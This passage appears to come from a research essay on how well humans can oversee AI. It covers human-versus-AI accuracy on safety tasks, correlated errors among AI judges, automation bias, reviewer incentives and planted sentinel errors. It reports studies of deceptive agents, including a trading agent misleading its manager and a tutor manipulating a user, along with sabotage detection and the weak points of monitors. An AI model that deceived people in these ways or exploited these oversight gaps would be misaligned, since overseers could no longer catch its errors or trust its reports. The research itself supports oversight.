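Results differ greatly between tasks, which the overall figures don't show. The table covers the 3,163 questions (out of 3,957) that the researchers kept for testing. The last two columns are again calculated from the published accuracies.

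| Task | Questions | People (%) | Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe robot plans | 511 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 51 | 18 |
| Deceptive messages | 371 | 46.9 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 55 | 54 |
| Sabotage (SHADE-Arena) | 106 | about 61 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 17 | about 25 |
| Which reply a user preferred | 412 | 46.1 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 70 | 100 |
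| Fair treatment of groups | 58 | 37.9 | 84.5 | 72.4 | 4 | 31 |
| Cultural knowledge | 1,227 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 67.0 | 134 | 156 |
| Facts found by web search | 240 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 89.2 | 24 | 26 |
| Reasoning | 238 | 39.9 | 49.2 | 47.1 | 27 | 49 |

The clearest human advantage was in judging robot plans. Raters decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it because it was dangerous. Excluding long multi-step tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. People were also too cautious, refusing 15 safe plans that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people correctly accepted.

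If the robot had refused every plan that either Sonnet or the people rejected, it would have avoided 48 more dangerous actions than with Sonnet alone, but made 15 more unnecessary refusals. That is a good trade if the danger is a kitchen fire. The advantage depends on the model. When people and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed about unsafe plans, people were right about 20 and wrong about 8. The advantage was also measured with only 11 unassisted raters, who judged about 175 plans each on average, at three ratings per plan.

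In judging whether messages were deceptive, people helped mostly by raising fewer false alarms. In one group of questions, a simulated trading agent reported to its manager after receiving inside information. Sonnet called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, while people called only two honest reports deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also caught every deceptive report that people caught, plus four that they missed.

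The task closest to a judgment about values asked which of two replies the original user had preferred. People agreed with the user 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, and neither rate was statistically distinguishable from chance. When people and Sonnet disagreed about nearly identical replies, people were right 42 times and Sonnet 25. When they disagreed about other pairs, people did much worse, and were right 28 times to Sonnet's 75. Raters did not see the earlier conversation, which the user had in mind when choosing, so this task provides little evidence about how well people can judge what somebody else values.

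People did worst on questions about fair treatment, which asked when different groups should be treated differently. The answers came from legislation and medical sources, and lay raters may not have known the law or the medicine.

Some of the human advantage on cultural questions came from the format. Raters marked each of four answers as true or false, and in 93% of questions exactly one was true. People won 96 disagreements and lost 23 when Sonnet marked several answers as true, but won only 20 and lost 133 when it marked exactly one. A developer might remove many of Sonnet's mistakes by telling it that usually only one answer is true.

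### When an opportunity is only luck

Opportunity can be a misleading measure on yes-or-no questions, because anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer is automatically right. Sonnet misjudged 198 of the 371 messages in the deception task, and people judged 55 of those correctly. Flipping a coin would have given the right answer for about 99 of the 198. It would also have given the wrong answer for about half of the messages that Sonnet judged correctly, but opportunity does not count those errors.

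Of the 382 test questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong, 125 came from the deception and preference tasks. People scored below 50% on both tasks, so many of these 125 correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Even an excellent router could not make use of lucky guesses, because it could not predict which guesses would be right.

In the robot task, by contrast, people corrected 51 of Sonnet's 111 errors, about as many as random guessing would have, but they were wrong on only 18 of the 400 plans that Sonnet got right. Random guessing would have been wrong on about 200. This low override risk shows that people were using real knowledge.

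### Why another AI adds less than a person

In fact-checking, a second AI tended to repeat the first one's mistakes, and Shi and colleagues found the same across their eight tasks. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's results was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and people. A perfect router choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, and one choosing between Sonnet and people would have scored 79.1%. Gemini could therefore have corrected Sonnet on about 8% of the questions, while people could have corrected it on about 12%, although Gemini and the people were almost equally accurate overall. On seven of the eight tasks, people could have corrected more of Sonnet's answers than Gemini could.

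Part of this difference may be noise, since careless mistakes and lucky guesses also lower the correlation. But other studies have found that AI models, including those from different companies, share many errors.

One way to express this is the *effective number* of independent judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

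*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. At that correlation, the nine models count as about 2.2 independent judges. The formula is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), which would give nine with no correlation and one with perfect correlation. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%).

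AI models' errors seem to become more alike as the models become more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found this pattern even among models from different companies with different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that accounts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for the models' accuracy. An AI reviewer may therefore approve errors it would have made itself.

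Newer models' errors also overlap heavily. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

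Similar training data and methods are an obvious explanation, but Hossain and colleagues did not establish the cause. They did find that small, freely downloadable models, like people, make errors nearly independent of the leading models' errors, with a correlation of just 0.07. But these small models were right only 66% of the time. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6-sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached as a group.

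### How routing missed the useful corrections

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. On average, the best routing rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse than using only people or only AI, whichever was more accurate on that task.

This comparison holds routing to a demanding standard, because an organization may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better at a task, and so can't always choose the better source. However, the researchers selected the best rules using the test results, which makes routing look better than it is.

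The average also gives small tasks as much weight as large ones and includes raters who had AI assistance. Pooling all test questions and using only unassisted raters gave slightly better results. The simple rule that improved Sonnet's factual answers, based on whether the raters agreed with each other more than the AI's attempts did, scored 67.9%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone. This gain was statistically significant, but a perfect router would have gained 12.1 points.

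On the three safety tasks (robot plans, deceptive messages and SHADE-Arena), this rule and both versions of the GPT-5.4-mini router all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five tasks, all three missed the same 3% or 4%.

On the robot plans, the reason was that Sonnet often made the same mistake all five times. In 39 cases, people correctly refused an unsafe plan that Sonnet had accepted every time, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer.

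For this task, having people judge every plan instead of Sonnet would have raised accuracy by 6.4 points, while the best routing rule raised it by 1.0. With Gemini as the AI, neither option would have made much difference.

More elaborate rules had similar trouble. One formula that combined Gemini's consistency with that of the raters chose Gemini every time and missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. Shi and colleagues trained a small add-on to Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to predict from its written reasoning whether its answer was right. On the SHADE-Arena records that Xu and colleagues had used, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for the consistency of five answers. They estimated that a perfect predictor could reach about 0.90, so there may be much more to learn about when a model is wrong. But across tasks, routing with the predictor did not consistently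 beat relying on Qwen alone or people alone, whichever was better.

### Assistance that removed the corrections

Both studies also tried to make raters more accurate with AI help. In one method, raters saw two or three possible answers with reasons for each. In the other, the AI divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

The table shows the percentage of human answers that were right, split by whether the AI's own answer was right. Xu and colleagues measured individual answers on the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Shi and colleagues measured group answers on all questions, with Sonnet suggesting answers and Gemini dividing the questions.

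| Study and method | AI right: unassisted | AI right: assisted | AI wrong: unassisted | AI wrong: assisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu: suggested answers | 44 | 61 | 19 | 25 |
| Xu: smaller questions | 44 | 36 | 19 | 21 |
| Shi: suggested answers | 76 | 84 | 37 | 21 |
| Shi: smaller questions | 78 | 89 | 36 | 22 |

In the newer study, overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with suggested answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with smaller questions. There was therefore less reason to consult people. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all questions, so with suggested answers, the share of all questions that Sonnet got wrong and people got right fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%.

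Help also made people less accurate on the robot task, where they could contribute the most. They judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller questions.

To limit over-reliance, Shi and colleagues put the suggested answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence. Yet when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% on user preferences. Sonnet's written reasons may have helped raters recognize its top answer, or may simply have made that answer more convincing.

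In one example, an assistant gave a medical answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognized the second statement as deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included that reading, but they also included a better-sounding argument that the statement was truthful, which two of the three assisted raters accepted.

Splitting a question into smaller ones was supposed to direct people to the parts where the AI needed help. But on the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, so raters mostly checked its work.

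The method failed on deception in the study by Xu and colleagues. Of the 17 deception cases among the low-confidence questions, GPT-5-mini alone judged 14 correctly, unassisted people judged 9 correctly, and people given the smaller questions judged none correctly. GPT-5-mini had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the task of judging the assistant. When an assistant posing as a tutor tried to manipulate someone who was asking about gardening, the raters received ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

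Suggested answers didn't reduce human corrections in that study, perhaps because people made so few without them. The questions were the hardest ones for GPT-5-mini, and unassisted people were right on only 19% of those it got wrong. When GPT-5-mini was wrong, participants who saw the suggestions still adopted one 61% of the time.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate Prolific studies with different people, and their records do not show that assignment was random. On the robot task, 11 people worked unassisted, 21 saw suggested answers and 43 answered smaller questions, so a few unusually good or careless raters could have affected the result. The assistants lacked web search, although Sonnet and Gemini had it when they answered the factual questions alone. The lack of search may explain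 much of the 26-point drop in people's accuracy on those questions when they saw Sonnet's suggestions.

The general pattern is still credible, because Microsoft's randomized trial with phishing emails also found that people missed more threats after seeing an AI's wrong verdict. Neither of these newer studies tested giving people evidence without a suggested answer, which seemed to be the most useful kind of help in fact-checking.

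### Task selection, expertise and newer models

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks where models did badly, so the 12.7% opportunity doesn't estimate how often people could correct AI in oversight generally. They reviewed more than 40 datasets and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a dataset because the model did too well. On one test of finding hidden flaws in computer code, for instance, it scored 95.8%, so people could have added at most 4.2 points.

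The choice of raters may have had the opposite effect. Almost all the human answers came from online workers without relevant expertise. A lawyer might have done better on fair treatment and a security engineer on sabotage. Experts' mistakes might also have overlapped less with the AI's, or more if the experts and the AI had learned from the same material. The studies don't show which of these would have happened.

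Neither study tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Both used SHADE-Arena, but their results allow only a rough estimate of AI progress. GPT-5-mini scored 57.8% on Xu and colleagues' test records, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.9% and Gemini 3 Flash 71.7% on the 106 records used by Shi and colleagues. Human scores also rose, from 42.2% to about 61%, although people had not become better at detecting sabotage. Differences in the raters, instructions and records must have contributed to that increase, and they may also account for some of the apparent AI progress.

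Newer models also do much better on some kinds of judgment than on others. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% on a general set of paired chatbot replies, compared with 66% for small open models. On a safety set, they averaged 71%, compared with 65% for the small models. The leading models' errors on the safety set were strongly correlated, at 0.60. They may share a weakness in judging safety, or they may agree on a reasonable standard that differs from the one used for the labels. Having people judge the same pairs and explain their choices would help separate errors from disagreements about the standard.

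## How attention and skill change when the AI is rarely wrong

In most experiments so far, reviewers were often shown the AI's mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on about a third of Shi and colleagues' questions, and Bono gave each phishing analyst two wrong verdicts in 25 emails. A 99.9% accurate AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases on average. A reviewer who could recognize that mistake may still miss it because they have stopped expecting to find anything, look less carefully where the AI found nothing, or are out of practice.

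### Missing what rarely appears

Psychologists study the first problem by asking people to search images for a target, such as a gun in a suitcase, and varying how many images contain one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

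People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. Professionals and novices did not clearly differ. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects.

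Demanding stronger evidence when targets are rare is partly reasonable. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is five times as likely to appear in an image with a tumor as in one without. If half of all images contain a tumor, an image with this shadow has an 83% chance of containing one. If only 1% do, the chance is under 5%. A reader trying to make as few mistakes as possible would report the shadow in the first case and ignore it in the second. The higher threshold does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening and security.

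Fast feedback may make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned the right answer after every image, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Berger and colleagues argue that feedback would help reviewers learn where an AI fails, but it would also show them that failures are rare.

Triage can make targets more common by removing harmless cases, but often only slightly. Jeremy Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4% of mammograms show cancer and an AI closes half of all cases, the share among the rest rises to only 0.8%. Targets are even rarer among cases that an AI has already cleared, such as the mammograms tagged as normal in the German screening project.

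### Looking less where the AI found nothing

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British health service's breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 at least six weeks later with a commercial AI. The AI marked every area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

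The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI was wrong on almost half of them. It missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, 26 of which showed cancer. The first two rows of the table give the median reader's results.

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers the AI missed: sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| AI false alarms: specificity | 21% | 39% |
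| Cancers the AI missed: fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| AI false alarms: length of each fixation | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

A missing mark did much more harm than a false one. Readers judged the false-alarm cases better with the AI than without it. This may be because each mark came with a score, and a low score reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when working alone, but only two did after the AI had marked it with scores of 35 and 10.

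Every reader worked without AI first, so by the second round they may simply have become less willing to recall anyone, which would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity. But *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which is evidence against a general effect of the second round. The changes were small. Fixations became 6% less frequent while sensitivity fell by almost half, so readers may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them.

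The size of the effect is uncertain because the study included just ten readers and 14 missed cancers. The study also doesn't show whether readers become less careful as the AI improves, because the AI's error rate never changed. Testing that would require comparable readers to work with AIs with different error rates.

A narrower search can be useful when the AI is right. Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening* describes a Dutch study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* reports that with AI, they looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the region containing the lesion.

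Experience gives some protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. The AI was right on the first 10 mammograms and wrong on 12 of the next 40. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the AI was right to 19.8% when it was wrong among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

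Less experienced readers may also be more vulnerable to false alarms than those in Taib and colleagues' study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI raised false alarms about brain scans. Inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way.

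### Whether skills fade

Reviewers who let an AI do the searching may get worse at searching themselves. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using AI to find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared only colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after, when they were using AI for other patients.

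The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something besides AI use may have changed. For instance, the centers performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

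| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also got no clear benefit from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose practice. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

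The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Regaining skill after stopping would be little help to a reviewer who uses AI every day and has to notice its mistakes as they occur.

Training with AI might even improve skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality, but the study compared only six doctors.

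### What it costs to make checking worthwhile

Reviewers may also stop checking because it rarely benefits them. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarizes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Their argument applies when an employer can't see how carefully reviewers check and pays them based on whether the final answers are right.

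Suppose a check costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches every error, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong in 1 of 20 cases, a reviewer who checks nothing still earns the bonus 95% of the time. Checking raises this to 100%, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 1 of 1,000 cases, checking raises the chance of a bonus from 99.9% to 100%, and the bonus must be at least $1,000. In general:

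bonus needed = cost of a check / (AI error rate × share of errors that a check catches)

The company has to pay this bonus in nearly every case, because nearly every answer is right. Suppose a missed error would cost the company $5,000. With an error in 1 of 1,000 cases, each check prevents an average loss of $5 for $1 of effort, so checking is worthwhile. But to encourage checking, the company would have to pay a bonus of $1,000 per case, far more than the $5 it saves. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The company might sensibly delay using the AI, accept its occasional failures or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

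Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under every payment rule based only on whether final answers are right, the required payment grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. More complicated rules may cost less, but they don't remove the problem. Ordinary spot checks don't solve it either, because if the employer verifies one answer in ten and pays only for those, each bonus must be ten times as large.

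An employer that kept the AI's original answers could pay reviewers only for correcting real errors. In the example, a $1,000 bonus for each correction would cost an average of $1 per case. But the employer would have to find out which corrections were right, and a reviewer would wait an average of 1,000 cases for a bonus.

These results are theoretical, and real reviewers may also care about their patients, their reputation or keeping their job. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding targets unequally helped people detect rare ones in laboratory searches, although how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward. Jain and colleagues offered fact-checkers double pay for good performance, but the fact-checkers still followed the AI's wrong verdicts too often.

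Yin and colleagues also assume that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the AI is wrong in 1 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects that error but spoils one of the 999 right answers adds nothing to accuracy. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins discusses an experiment in which recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed the AI. He argues that employers should remove people from such simple prediction tasks instead of trying to make them pay attention. That makes sense where people can't improve on the AI, but it's a poor reason to remove a reviewer who can learn something the AI doesn't know.

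### Why predictable weaknesses are cheaper to supervise

Suppose two AIs each make 10 errors in 10,000 cases, and it costs $1 for a person to check a case. The first AI's errors could be anywhere, so catching them all requires checking every case, which costs $10,000. The second AI's errors are all in 200 cases that people can recognize in advance, such as X-rays of patients with metal implants, so catching them all costs $200.

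The difference in bonuses is even larger. The second AI is wrong in 1 in 20 of the 200 cases, so a bonus of $20 per correct answer is enough, which totals $4,000. For the first AI, the bonus is $1,000 for each of 10,000 cases, which totals $10 million. Reviewers of the second AI would also see errors often enough to keep expecting them.

Cachon therefore considers knowing when to trust the AI a separate skill from finding or fixing its mistakes, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. A radiologist who knew which diseases the AI reads well could leave those to the AI and concentrate on the others. But the AI's weak areas are hard to identify. GPT-5-mini's confidence, for example, was not a useful guide to where it was wrong on the deception tasks.

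### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose making the AI give deliberately wrong answers in some cases and paying reviewers for catching these *sentinel* errors. If 2% of cases contain a planted error and each one caught earns $50, a careful reviewer earns an average of $1 per case. This pays for the effort of checking, however rare the AI's real errors are. In simulations based on an election survey, the method, combined with a better choice of which answers to check, cut the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by about 80%. But the simulated workers behaved as the theory assumes, and Yin and colleagues did not test the method on people.

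Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards that the weapon was fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, but performance data are classified.

Becker and colleagues tested planted targets on students who searched images for letters. In two of the experiments, the share of rare targets that students found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the other. False alarms stayed rare. Planting targets added 50 images for every 150 real ones, and in most of the experiments students also took longer to decide that an image contained no target.

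When every planted target was a T, students became better at finding Ts but not Os, and vice versa. Planted AI errors might therefore prepare reviewers only for mistakes the organization already knows about. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real mistakes, which would look realistic but have the same limitation.

Planted cases may not be the best use of reviewers' time either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) used a laboratory search task to compare having two people examine each image with having one person examine it and spend the time saved on images with planted targets. With planted targets, people found more of the real targets but also seemed to raise more false alarms, and they were not clearly better at telling targets from non-targets. In the first experiment, the average time to decide that an image contained no target rose from 13.5 to 22.8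 seconds. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

Extra false alarms would matter even more for a very accurate AI. In the example with sentinels, reviewers would see about 20 planted errors for every real one. If this made them suspicious enough to overturn even a few correct answers in every 1,000, they would do more harm than good, unless missed errors were much worse than mistaken corrections.

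### Reading first, working without AI and auditing

Asking people for a verdict before they see the AI's should keep a negative AI result from making them search less. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers working alone caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, which suggests how much this could help. But people can still change their verdict after seeing the AI's, as some doctors in the ECG study did, and reading first made little difference to the results in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether reading first prevents missed cancers in routine work. Reading first also requires a person to read every case in full, which gives up much of the time that triage is meant to save.

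Regularly working without AI might preserve people's skills. Wharton mentions this idea but reports no measured effect. During those periods, people would lose the AI's help, which was substantial for the less experienced Norwegian doctors. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted cases to detect when a person's performance drops and they need a break, but didn't test this. There is also little evidence on how often reviewers should rotate between tasks.

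AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that added heatmaps to the AI's display to show which parts of an image had influenced it. In cases that the researchers had manipulated, automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0% of junior radiologists' decisions. Taib and colleagues suggest setting the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. But more marks take longer to check, with the median reading time rising from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

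Random audits can reveal kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant, but they are a slow way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. If the AI is wrong in 1 of 1,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no errors, in which case a reviewer who approved everything would get a perfect score. Finding about ten errors would take a sample of 10,000, and someone would have to establish the right answer for every case.

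## Judgments about aims, acceptable risk and responsibility

An audit can establish whether an alert came from a real attack, but not whether a hospital should shut down a server because of a 10% chance of an attack, or how many honest customers' accounts a bank may freeze to stop one thief. These decisions depend partly on facts, but also on how bad each kind of harm is compared with the others, and auditors have no answer key for that.

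### How many false alarms one missed case is worth

Suppose someone considers one missed case as bad as *k* false alarms. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, they should act whenever the probability of a real problem is above this threshold:

threshold = 1 / (1 + *k*)

This formula gives the earlier thresholds of 33% for the radiologist (*k* = 2) and 21% for the online retailer (*k* = 3.75).

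When the London arbitrators overruled the AI, they avoided about 25 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed. Someone who would accept at most 10 unnecessary recalls to find one more cancer would approve of their decisions. Someone who would accept 50 would want them to have recalled every woman the AI flagged, assuming further tests would have found the cancers. More accurate measurements can't show which person is right.

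People can also disagree about what to do in a single case, even when they agree on the risks. Suppose a hospital's security software finds signs of ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, on the server that holds patient records. Disconnecting the server would stop an attack but force staff to work on paper overnight. The head of security and the head of emergency care agree that there is a 10% chance of a real attack, and they agree on how likely each outcome is to harm patients.

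| | One missed attack is as bad as | Threshold | Decision at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of security | 20 unnecessary shutdowns | 4.8% | Shut down |
| Head of emergency care | 5 unnecessary shutdowns | 16.7% | Keep running |

The head of security gives more weight to the many patients whose care would suffer during weeks of disruption, and the head of emergency care gives more to the few who might come to harm tonight, but neither has made a mistake.

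Some apparent disagreements about acceptable risk are really about facts. If one of two people expected a shutdown to delay treatment for 40 patients and the true figure was 4, a better forecast might bring them to the same decision. Software could also catch inconsistencies, such as when the same person shuts down a server at 5% risk on Monday and leaves a similar one running at 30% on Tuesday.

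A better AI makes differences in values matter less often. These two people disagree only when the probability is between 4.8% and 16.7%. If a more accurate system put the chance of an attack at 1% or 60%, they would agree. But some choices would remain even if the AI were always certain. If the attackers are definitely copying old patient records but not locking anything, the hospital still has to weigh those patients' privacy against tonight's emergency care.

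### Why a correct prediction isn't consent

The argument for leaving such decisions to people starts with the rights of those who have to live with the result. A surgeon may be certain that a patient would agree to an operation but still has to ask, because the patient has the right to refuse. By the same reasoning, predicting exactly how patients would weigh two risks would not give an AI the right to choose between them. Hospitals can't ask every patient about every server, so a director decides on the patients' behalf, but patients can at least demand reasons, complain to a regulator or press for the director's removal.

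Under this argument, authority belongs to particular people, who may not include the person reviewing the AI's output. When a bank freezes an account, the customer may miss a rent payment while the bank avoids a loss. The analyst who approves the freeze works for the bank and may know nothing about the rent. Neither the analyst's approval nor the AI's recommendation amounts to the customer's consent. But the customer's wishes don't always settle the question, since a customer who believes a fraudster's story may insist on sending money.

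The argument also doesn't require a person to judge every case. A hospital board could decide in advance that one missed attack is as bad as ten unnecessary shutdowns, and have software apply the resulting threshold of 9%. People would still have made the value judgment, probably with more thought than an administrator deciding alone in the middle of the night. The hospital would need someone on call mainly for situations the board hadn't considered, such as an alert that arrives while ambulances are bringing in train crash victims.

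### Predicting what people would choose

On the opposing view, a hurried reviewer's decision is poor evidence of what anyone values. An AI could question people at length beforehand and then predict what they would choose if they had time to think. It would not need to be very accurate to match human representatives. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled studies that asked relatives and other representatives which treatments a patient would want, and found that the representatives were right 68% of the time.

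Language models have had some success at predicting people's survey answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. It predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Its accuracy also varied less across racial and ideological groups than when it had only demographic details.

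*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) was a broader test with less encouraging results. It compared people's answers in 19 studies with those of models that had detailed information about each person. The models were about 75% accurate, but models that knew only demographic details did just as well. The detailed information did improve the correlation between a person's answers and the model's, but only to about 0.2. Predictions were better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A bank that relied on such predictions might therefore misjudge its poorer customers most often, and those customers can miss the rent if the bank freezes their account.

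Medical preferences may be harder to predict, and there is less evidence about them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) examines how medical language models respond when a patient states a preference. It notes that research on bias in these models has concentrated on patients' demographics rather than their stated values. A model could give the same advice to every demographic group and still ignore what individual patients say they want.

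*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) tests whether model-generated preferences are reliable enough to guide decisions in hospitals and clinics. For appointment scheduling, AI agents played different stakeholders and scored the importance of each goal. A method that used the average weights given to the goals and one that allowed for uncertainty in those weights chose different plans in 10 of 16 comparisons for outpatient clinics and in 5 of 6 for emergency departments. When the agents discussed their scores, they could become less responsive to conditions at the clinic, and the differences between stakeholders could disappear or reverse. These results show how unstable the generated preferences are, but they don't measure how far they are from the preferences of real patients and staff.

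None of this research shows that models can predict how people would weigh a server shutdown or a frozen account after careful thought. In a study by Shi and colleagues, neither the raters nor Claude clearly beat chance at identifying which of two replies a user had preferred. Even a weak prediction can be useful when nobody can ask the person, as with an unconscious patient, but otherwise it has to be judged against the person's own answer.

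### What the law requires of human reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains.

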